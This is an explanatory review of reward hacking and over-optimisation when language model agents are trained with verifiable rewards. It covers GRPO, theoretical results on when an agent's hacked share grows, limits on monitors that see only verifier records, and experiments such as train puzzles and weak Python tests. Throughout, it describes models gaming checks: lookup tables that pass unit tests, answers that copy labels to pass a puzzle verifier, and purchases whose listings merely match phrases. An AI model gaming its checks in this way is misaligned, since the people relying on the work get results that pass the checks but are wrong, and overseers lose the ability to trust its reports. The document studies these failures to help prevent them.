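# Over-optimisation of verifiable rewards in language model agents, and continual adaptation as a remedy

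## How agents are trained on verifiable rewards, and two ways it can fail

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a computer program check the model's work and using the result as the reward. The program may compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or check which product an agent has bought. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented language models, introduced the term. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that he and his co-workers first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards, but dropped the phrase because some tasks, such as programming, have many right solutions and only a check that all of them can pass. By his account, OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry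 soon followed.

Developers now also use the method to train agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps by calling tools, reading pages or running commands. This training can fail in two ways. The agent may stop looking for a better approach once it finds one that works, or it may learn to pass the check without doing the task the check is meant to verify.

### A purchase in a simulated shop

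Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a mock online store with 1.18 million products scraped from amazon.com, and had crowd workers write 12,087 shopping instructions for it. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent starts at a search page, where it types a query. On every other page it can only click to open a product, choose a colour or size, see the next page of results, return to the search page, or buy, which ends the attempt.

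The agent's *policy* is a function that gives the probability that it will take each available action in a given situation. In a language model agent, the model is the policy, since it assigns probabilities to possible continuations of everything it has read and done so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the purchase. Because the policy is probabilistic, the same instruction can lead to different rollouts. For example, the agent may compare several shoes in one rollout and buy the first it finds in another. The agent usually receives a reward only at the end of the rollout, and training then changes the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable.

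In WebShop a program computes the reward from the product bought:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit (1 or 0)}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The sneaker instruction contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is four. A shoe that meets every requirement except the colour scores three quarters. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$, which compares the texts of two listings, lowers the score for a product of the wrong kind, such as butter in place of plant-based meat. Yao and colleagues count a purchase as a success only if $r = 1$. If the designer rewards those purchases with 1 and all others with 0, the program becomes a *verifier* in the RLVR sense, because it sets the reward by accepting or rejecting an outcome.

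### Why a verifier is still a proxy

The older source of reward for language models is a reward model, a neural network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses to predict which response they would prefer. Its score serves as the reward. This suits tasks that no simple program could grade, such as explaining opportunity cost. But it can be wrong, and training can lead the language model to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Lambert mentions models that repeated rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave those tokens high scores.

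A verifier replaces the learned judge with a fixed rule. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this removes the reward model's error, but a solution can still pass without being correct, for instance because the tests were weak. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that anchoring the reward to ground truth "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking" (behaviour that raises the reward at the expense of what the designers want), since a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. But it also acknowledges that models will produce solutions that pass verification and fail to generalise.

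A compiler can verify that a program compiles, but people usually want more from a program than that. Lambert illustrates verification with a request for a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, and with three tests that check whether it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. A function that only looks up these three answers in a table would pass every test and earn the full reward. Here the *true objective*, what the designers want whether or not anything measures it, is a working Fibonacci function. The *proxy reward*, which training actually optimises, is based on three matching outputs. The lookup function is an *accepted error*, a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the true objective.

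The shop has a similar gap. Yao and colleagues drew their product attributes from the wording of titles and descriptions. They selected characteristic two-word phrases by frequency and removed the unusable ones by hand, which left a pool of 670. A shoe therefore matches "waterproof" if its listing led to that label, and the program cannot test whether the shoe keeps water out. A waterproof shoe can also lack the label because its seller used other words. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier by two error rates, one for wrong answers that it accepts and one for right answers that it rejects. Both errors distort training, but wrongful acceptances are more relevant here because they reward bad work, whereas wrongful rejections discourage good work.

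### From verdicts to updates

To turn rewards into changes of the model's weights, many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, because the model may solve that task nearly every time. What matters is whether a rollout did better than expected. Earlier practice was to train a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO does without it. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts for the same task (64 per question in the DeepSeekMath experiments) and takes the group's average as the expectation. The *advantage* of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

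$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

When the only reward comes at the end of a rollout, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. Training makes the tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap on how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability limits the change, as does a penalty on the distance between the new policy and a reference policy, usually the one training started from.

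Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the sneaker instruction. In two it buys shoes the shopper would like. In two more it buys shoes that leak but whose listings contain the right phrases, so these are accepted errors. The verifier rejects the other four. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, with a mean of 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 if we divide by the number of rollouts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each rejected one gets −1. (Some software divides by seven, which gives ±0.94 and doesn't affect the argument.) The right-hand columns show what the same eight rollouts would have received from a check that made no errors.

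| Rollouts | Reward from the verifier | Advantage | Reward from a perfect check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 accepted errors | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 rejected | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The flawed check trains the agent towards the errors instead of away from them. It also weakens the push towards the correct purchases, because these no longer stand out from the group. No later step of the calculation restores the difference between the two. The original GRPO formula can make this worse, because it divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A short accepted rollout therefore gets more weight per token than a long one, which favours the error when it is also the shortcut.

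Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, state more generally that with a reward of 0 or 1, RLVR maximises the probability that a response is accepted, regardless of how much of that probability comes from correct responses and how much from accepted errors. They call the fraction of accepted responses that are errors the *hacked share*, which is one half in the example, and derive the conditions under which training increases it.

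If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the task contributes nothing to the model's update. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers select training problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. An agent that passes on every attempt also learns nothing more from the reward on that task, even if a better approach exists.

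### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version, which Lambert also gives, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLVR the measure is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. Before training, this may be a fair guide to the true objective, because few rollouts pass by accident. Training then selects for whatever passes, so the acceptance rate may stop tracking the true objective.

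*Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy reward past the point where the true objective stops improving and starts to fall, even as the proxy reward keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on fresh examples of the same task. An overfitted model fails to generalise even though the metric is sound, whereas an over-optimised model really does improve on the metric, but the metric doesn't quite match the true objective. In code, the two can be hard to tell apart. The Fibonacci table would fail on fresh inputs, as an overfitted model would, but it also does exactly what the three tests reward.

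Researchers disagree about how prone RLVR is to this. Lambert holds that over-optimisation is unavoidable with learned reward models, but considers models robust to it in mathematics and code with verifiable answers. He notes that many developers have removed the penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point, because they found their rewards harder to exploit. His confidence seems reasonable for a sum of prime numbers, where the program compares one number with another. It seems less justified for three unit tests or a shop that matches phrases, and a developer who drops the penalty in those settings also loses one of the safeguards against over-optimisation.

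### Stopping too soon and going too far

*Premature convergence* means settling on a suboptimal policy because exploration stops too early, which can happen even when the reward is entirely correct. For example, in WebShop, Yao and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate human shoppers and then continued with reinforcement learning, adding a term to the training objective to keep the agent's choices varied and so prevent premature convergence. The average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the average rollout shrank from 9.4 steps to fewer than five, and the agent made fewer searches and looked at fewer products. It did better on attributes, product type and price, but its score on options such as size and colour fell from 45.2 to 38.9.

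The share of fully successful purchases fell from 29.1 to 28.7 per cent, a difference of about two purchases across 500 test instructions, which is too small to support a conclusion. The shorter search is more informative. The formula rewarded correct options throughout training, and human experts averaged 82.1 under it, so far better policies existed and would have scored higher. The agent had found a quick routine and kept to it. Yao and colleagues conclude that training needs a better balance between exploring and exploiting.

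In over-optimisation, the reward is wrong and the search goes too far. For example, some sellers in the shop might pad their listings with every popular phrase, and the agent might discover them. Its purchases would pass the check and the average reward would rise, but shoppers would receive shoes that leak. More exploration would have led the agent to the padded listings sooner, so a remedy for premature convergence can make over-optimisation worse. Designers therefore need to know which failure they are dealing with. One test is whether a policy with an even higher reward would be an improvement. It would be in premature convergence, but in over-optimisation it would produce more of the behaviour the designers did not want. The reward curve alone is not enough to distinguish the two, because a better policy may exist even when the reward has levelled off, and a steady rise may come from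 errors that the check accepts. A single run can even show both failures, if the agent finds an accepted error early and never tries the correct solution that would have earned the same reward.

Either failure can leave a *brittle policy*, one that succeeds in the training conditions and fails when a condition it relied on changes. An agent that converged too soon might always paste the instruction into the search box and buy the first result. Yao and colleagues wrote that rule by hand as a baseline and tested it on live shopping sites with 100 instructions. It succeeded 19 per cent of the time on Amazon and 7 per cent on eBay, presumably because it depends heavily on how a site ranks its results. When the rule succeeded, the purchase did meet the specification. The Fibonacci table is brittle for a different reason, which is that the reward accepted it although it never solved the task. It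 fails if the designers test the twelfth number instead of the tenth. Failure under changed conditions therefore shows that a policy was narrow, but not whether the search or the reward made it so.

### Rewarding an agent for continuing to adapt

Every reward discussed so far has been an *extrinsic reward*, which the environment or a verifier supplies for success at the task. An *intrinsic reward* is computed by the learner from its own experience, for instance for reaching a new situation or making progress. Yao and colleagues suggested using intrinsic rewards to restore the exploration their agent had lost.

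*Continual adaptation* means that an agent keeps changing its behaviour in response to new experience instead of stopping at a fixed solution. This does not have to involve changing the model's weights. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2025) lists three mechanisms: further training, which changes the weights; memory, which keeps past experience available without retraining; and skills, which are reusable procedures that an agent can acquire through training or retrieve from a library.

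In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas to address premature convergence. They propose rewarding an agent for improving on its earlier attempts, in addition to the extrinsic reward for success, and having it store lessons from those attempts for later use. They argue that such an agent will keep exploring after its first success and so learn better policies, which also work well in conditions it did not encounter in training.

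## What theory says about optimising an imperfect verifier

A proxy reward can differ from the true objective and still be safe to optimise. Theorists have tried to establish when optimising such a proxy causes harm and, more recently, whether a developer could notice that harm from the training data.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ the same quantity under the true objective. The two rewards are *hackable* if the agent has two available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

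$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. The robot may skip the kitchen, but this proxy is unhackable because increasing the reward never reduces the value to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, even though the owner values two clean rooms more than one. Equal rewards can also be hackable when the rooms differ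 in value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal rewards are still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5.

These safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. With the reward for attic and bedroom again, a robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing earns 0.1 on average. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day earns nothing, though the owner values this ten times as much as the occasional attic cleaning. Skalse and colleagues prove that, leaving aside rewards that give every policy the same value, a proxy is unhackable on the set of all policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true objective does. The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy reward,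 or only policies that are almost deterministic.

A useful unhackable proxy does exist for a finite list of policies, under a mild condition. The original theorem stated this condition too loosely, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it. With only two policies, for instance, any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the designer's ranking or reverse it.

A language model samples its responses from a probability distribution, so a verifier that accepts even one wrong response will usually be hackable. For example, a policy that always gives that wrong response scores 1, while a policy that is right half the time and otherwise fails the check scores only 0.5.

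By itself, this is weak evidence of danger. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict, and Skalse and colleagues agree it may be too strict. The definition covers any two policies, even if training would never lead from one to the other. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable because the robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change. No robot will discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. To predict harm, we need to know which policies training passes through.

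### Why a proxy first helps and then harms

The best-known early measurements of that path concern learned reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judgements by treating the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from this model, and then optimised GPT-3 language models against these smaller proxies.

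They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of a response, taken over responses from the new policy. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

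The first formula describes reinforcement learning, and the second describes best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model's weights stay the same and a program picks whichever of $n$ responses has the highest proxy score. In both, $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ governs how quickly they turn into losses. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the true score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning and at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$. Beyond the peak, the true score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was less steep. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

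The formulas may not carry over to RLVR. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to reward models scoring responses unlike any in their training data. A unit test has no training data, so optimising against it needn't produce a curve of the same shape.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give an explanation that applies to any proxy in a finite environment. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Together, these points fill a convex body with flat faces. A reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction. Two rewards are similar if the angle between their directions is small.

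If training always takes the steepest route, it first moves the policy straight in the direction of the proxy reward. This also increases the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. At some point the policy reaches a face of the body, typically because it has stopped taking some action altogether and cannot take it any less. It can then only move along the face, in whichever direction still increases the proxy reward. If that direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, every further step reduces the true reward. The proxy is as accurate as before, but no change still available to the policy increases both rewards. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy direction, so the risk of reducing the true reward grows as optimisation continues.

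To measure how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states. In each, they optimised a series of proxies that were progressively less similar to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. Because the rewards were randomly generated, this figure is not an estimate of how often a real test suite would cause the effect.

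The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that might separate the true reward from the proxy. If a training step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true reward is at most $\varphi + \theta$, so the step is certain to be harmless only while this sum stays below 90 degrees. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, so the developer should stop as soon as

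$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \cdot \lVert R_1 \rVert,$$

where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the gain per unit of distance straight along the proxy's direction. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, for example, training would end once progress had slowed to half its initial rate.

In the experiments this rule prevented the decline every time, but it often stopped too soon because it guards against every true reward within the angle. The average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable value for $\theta$. If the developer sets it too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from an independent evaluation of the true objective, such as expert judgement. This is difficult in RLVR, where developers use a verifier partly to avoid such judgements.

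### Acceptance and the hacked share

Moya and colleagues analyse RLVR itself. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, averaged over all prompts, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are hacked, meaning wrong. A response is then wrong but accepted with probability $p_H = pq$. If the verifier accepts every correct response, a response is correct with probability $p_G = p(1-q)$. The average reward is $p$.

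Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $q$ from 0.3 to 0.6. The reward rises by a third, but correctness falls from 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Accepted errors rise by 0.30, from 0.18 to 0.48, which equals the 0.20 gain in reward plus the 0.10 loss in correctness.

To find out when training does this, Moya and colleagues model it as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously in the direction that increases $p$ fastest. Call this direction $g$, the gradient of $p$ with respect to the weights. Acceptance then rises at the rate $\lVert g \rVert^2$ and never falls. With a dot for the rate of change over training time, correctness changes at the rate

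$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the gain in correct responses from rising acceptance, and the second is the loss as accepted responses shift towards errors. Correctness falls when the loss exceeds the gain. Moya and colleagues prove that training passes through a pair of policies that meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking if and only if correctness falls at some moment. A growing share of errors among accepted responses (the hacked share) is therefore not enough to meet the definition, because correctness can still improve if acceptance rises fast enough.

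### When the hacked share grows

The hacked share rises and falls with $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$, the logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses. This logarithm is easier to work with. Each response belongs to one of three groups: correct ($G$), accepted error ($H$) or rejected ($N$). For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase that group fastest in proportional terms. The chain rule then gives

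$$\dot z = (s_H - s_G)\cdot g,$$

so the hacked share grows if an update increases errors by a larger proportion than it increases correct responses.

We can write $g$ in two ways. Acceptance is the sum of $p_G$ and $p_H$, so $g = p\,[(1-q)s_G + q s_H]$. It is also one minus the probability of rejection, so $g = -(1-p)s_N$. Multiplying the first expression by $1-p$ and the second by $p$, and adding them, gives

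$$g = p(1-p)\big[(s_G - s_N) + q\,(s_H - s_G)\big].$$

Substituting this into the equation for $\dot z$ produces the growth condition:

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

*Hack bias* is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so the update pushes a policy more strongly towards these errors if it already produces many of them. If the directions stay the same, growth in this share makes further growth more likely.

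*Correctness-to-hack leakage* can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour errors even more. In the shop, for instance, an agent might learn to look for the requested phrases in a listing, which would help it avoid unsuitable shoes but would favour padded listings even more than honest ones. Leakage is negative when the changes favour errors less than correct responses, as might happen if the agent learned to compare a listing with the product's technical specification. If leakage is negative enough to outweigh hack bias, the hacked share shrinks.

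Moya and colleagues tested the condition in simulated contextual bandits, simple learning problems in which the learner sees a situation, chooses one response and receives a reward. With an initial hacked share of 0.1, correctness improved. With 0.3, it rose and then declined, and with 0.5 it declined from the start. The reward increased in all three cases, so the reward curves alone would not have revealed the declines in correctness.

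### The smallest case

The condition is very simple for a policy with one prompt and three possible responses, one from each group. Moya and colleagues assign each response a number, $\theta_G$, $\theta_H$ or $\theta_N$, and apply the softmax function, which makes each response's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its number.

Training adjusts the three numbers. In the order $G$, $H$, $N$, the difference $s_H - s_G$ is $(-1, 1, 0)$ and $s_G - s_N$ is $(1, 0, -1)$. The leakage is therefore −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows when $2q - 1 > 0$, or $q > 1/2$. Leakage is negative because each response has its own number, and raising the number for the correct response does not raise the number for the error.

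Correctness changes at the rate

$$\dot p_G = p_G(1-p)\big[p_G(1-p_G) - p_H^2 + p(1-p)\big].$$

The table applies these formulas to three starting points. The figures are an independent calculation, not experimental results from Moya and colleagues.

| Correct, accepted error, rejected | Hacked share | Rate of acceptance | Rate of hacked share | Rate of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.40 | +0.095 | −0.012 | +0.063 |
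| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.60 | +0.095 | +0.012 | +0.032 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.86 | +0.077 | +0.018 | −0.0018 |

When the correct response, the accepted error and the rejected response have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the error grows faster than the correct response, but correctness still improves because both take probability from the rejected response. At 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the rejected response has less probability to lose. Rising acceptance adds 0.0111 to the rate of change in correctness, but the shift towards errors subtracts 0.0129, so correctness falls. The policy in the middle row will reach the same stage later, because as rejected responses become rare, the gain shrinks with the square of their probability and the loss only in proportion to it. Correctness must therefore eventually fall from any start with a hacked share above one half, even if it rises at first.

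Under Karwowski and colleagues' geometry, correctness would rise instead of declining. Steepest ascent on the probabilities themselves would divide the rejected response's probability equally between the other two, moving the policy in the bottom row from 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.25, 0.75 and 0. Correctness falls here because training adjusts the numbers from which the probabilities are computed, and the push that each accepted response receives is proportional to how often the policy already produces it. The accepted error starts out more probable than the correct response, so it receives a larger push and its lead grows.

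The threshold of one half is specific to this example. In the bandit that started at 0.3, the hacked share grew from well below one half. A neural network uses the same weights for all its responses, so leakage may be positive, in which case the hacked share can grow from any starting value.

### Random errors are different

The theory is more reassuring for verifiers that make random mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, assume that every wrong response has the same chance of passing. They define $J$ as the fraction of correct responses the verifier accepts minus the fraction of wrong ones it accepts. In their model of GRPO, wrong responses die out whenever $J$ is above zero. Noise then slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. Training makes the policy worse only if $J$ is negative, which means wrong responses are more likely to pass than correct ones.

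In the bottom row of the table, the verifier accepts every correct response and two thirds of the wrong ones (0.6 out of 0.9), so $J$ is one third. Correctness is falling, even though the policy should be learning by Rad and colleagues' criterion. This happens because the same wrong response passes every time, so the policy can specialise in it. As it does, the wrong response that the verifier rejects disappears, nearly all the remaining wrong responses pass, and $J$ drops towards zero. A low error rate measured before training would therefore offer little protection if the policy can learn to trigger the errors at will. Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate.

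### What the training record cannot reveal

Even if reward curves can hide a growing hacked share, the rest of the training data might expose it. RLVR leaves a record of every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients. Moya and colleagues prove three limits on how this record can be used if the verdicts are its only information about correctness.

The proofs all use the fact that training depends on the verifier's verdicts, which do not depend on which accepted responses are really correct. Two worlds could have the same verifier, starting weights and random choices, and differ only in which accepted responses are correct. At the first step, the policy would receive the same prompt and give the same response in both worlds, so the verifier would return the same verdict and training would make the same update. The same would then hold at every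 later step, so the two training records would be identical. In the earlier shop example, the verifier accepted four purchases, two of which were shoes that leak. If the other two had leaked instead, the record would contain the same listings, rewards and updates.

A monitor that uses only the verifier's record can't distinguish a case where every accepted response is correct from one where some are errors, because the record is the same in both. Its probability of raising the alarm when there are errors therefore equals its probability of a false alarm when there are none. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, because it would also be the same in both cases.

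Suppose a developer knows that some accepted responses are wrong and wants a monitor to identify them. The monitor can't guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss. For any world where some accepted responses are correct and others are wrong, there is a second world where the two groups are swapped. Both worlds contain errors, so the developer's knowledge doesn't distinguish them. Any label the monitor gives an accepted response is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its probability of error is at least one half in at least one of them.

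*Selective reduction.* A developer might reduce errors without identifying each one. The third result concerns a controller that modifies the updates to make accepted errors less probable without making correct responses less probable. It would have to make the same modification in both swapped worlds. But the errors in one world are the correct responses in the other, so a modification that succeeds in the first must fail in the second. This conflict exists from the start of training, and choosing modifications at random doesn't avoid it.

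The third limit also applies to the penalty that keeps a policy close to a reference policy. If the KL divergence from the reference is $K$, the probability of accepted errors can differ from the reference's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. With $K$ at 0.02, it can change by no more than 0.1. This bound is useful if the reference policy rarely makes such errors, and it fits with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. But the penalty doesn't determine whether errors become more or less likely. Moya and colleagues show that a related penalty, which keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted responses close to its reference value, can increase errors if the policy has come to favour the correct response more strongly than the reference did.

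### How far the results reach

The growth condition holds exactly only under gradient flow. Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of rollouts and takes steps of finite size, and its optimisers and caps can change the direction of an update. Moya and colleagues also saw reward rise and correctness fall when they trained a small language model with GRPO to replace digits, but the condition describes the tendency at a single moment and doesn't predict a whole run. The arguments about detection and identification depend less on this idealisation, because they require only that training uses no information about correctness beyond the verdicts, which is also true of ordinary GRPO.

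The analysis assumes a fixed verifier and a fixed distribution of prompts. If a developer adds tests during training, the acceptance rate and the hacked share can change even though the policy has not, and the new verdicts may differ between worlds that previously looked identical. The analysis also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If it sometimes does, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer, because the policy may be losing correct responses that the verifier rejected. The impossibility results still hold without this second assumption, because dropping it only adds possible worlds.

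More importantly, these are worst-case results. They rule out a method that works for every assignment of correctness compatible with the verdicts, but many of those assignments are absurd. One treats the three-entry Fibonacci table as correct and every working Fibonacci function as wrong. A programmer who reads the code can dismiss that assignment because she knows what a Fibonacci function is, which is knowledge from outside the record. A language model that reads the responses might do the same, so a monitor could succeed on particular tasks.

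A verifier's errors are harder to detect when the response alone doesn't show whether it is correct. A listing may describe a shoe as waterproof whether or not it leaks, and reading the listing won't reveal which is true. Someone has to test the shoe, so Moya and colleagues use audits that reveal whether selected accepted responses are correct. An agent that judges its own progress by the verifier's verdicts also lacks this information.

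## Training experiments with flawed verifiers

A verifier's verdicts alone cannot show which accepted responses are wrong, so experiments on reward hacking need a second measure of success that training does not use. Some researchers choose tasks simple enough for a program to compute the true result. Others run many more tests than the reward uses, or ask stronger language models to judge the responses.

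### Train puzzles and the lists that solve them

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The task is to find the shortest rule that explains the labels. For example, train 0 may have a red car and go east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

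The verifier applies the model's answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the correct labels. A model can therefore pass by copying the labels from the question, for example by answering "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". This list is an accepted error, because it doesn't explain the labels and can't be used to predict the direction of a new train.

Helff and colleagues devised *isomorphic perturbation testing* to expose such lists. They rename every train and car, keep the colours and other properties, and apply the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the puzzle no longer contains a train 0. An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut. Unlike the original check, the test requires an answer to work whatever the trains are called. It needs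 only the model's answer, so it also works on closed models.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty. Eight models had, as far as outsiders can tell, no RLVR training, and none of them produced a shortcut. GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI presumably did train with RLVR, produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (although the counts by difficulty add up to 83). The share of the hardest 250 puzzles for which it found a real rule also rose with reasoning effort, from 8 to 23 to 44 per cent. The smaller GPT-5-nano found a real rule for only 3 per cent of the hardest puzzles and used a shortcut on 184 of them, a hacked share of about 96 per cent.

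Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but their results don't fully support this. Two openly documented RLVR models, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, produced no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which received more RLVR training under the same set-up, produced 13. RLVR may therefore lead to shortcuts only after enough training. Comparisons between companies' models also cannot rule out other causes.

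A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, using the original check to reward one copy and the check on renamed puzzles to reward the other. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original check then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

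Since the runs differed only in the verifier, the lenient check very probably caused the shortcuts. The share of hacked solutions grew, but the score on renamed puzzles did not fall, so the experiment did not show the decline that defines over-optimisation. All of the evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether models would take similar shortcuts in mathematical or causal reasoning.

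### Weak tests that did little harm

The train verifier has one large gap that a model can use on every puzzle, whereas ordinary test suites have many small gaps. Zhang (2026) measured how these small gaps affect training in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The original MBPP suite has about three tests per problem. An extension, MBPP+, supplies about 105 tests per problem that are more demanding, and some programs that pass the original tests fail them.

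Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 programming problems for 400 steps of GRPO. Five runs used the original tests to set the reward, and five matching runs used the extra tests. For both sets of runs, Zhang measured real ability by the pass rate on 292 other programming problems, scored with extra tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the criteria for judging the result before the data existed.

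The models trained on the weak tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward. On the other problems they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the whole interval was within that limit.

The criterion was generous, though, because training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on those from a second benchmark. A loss of 0.74 points would be between a quarter and a half of that gain. The experiment shows that the weak tests did no large harm, but it does not rule out moderate harm.

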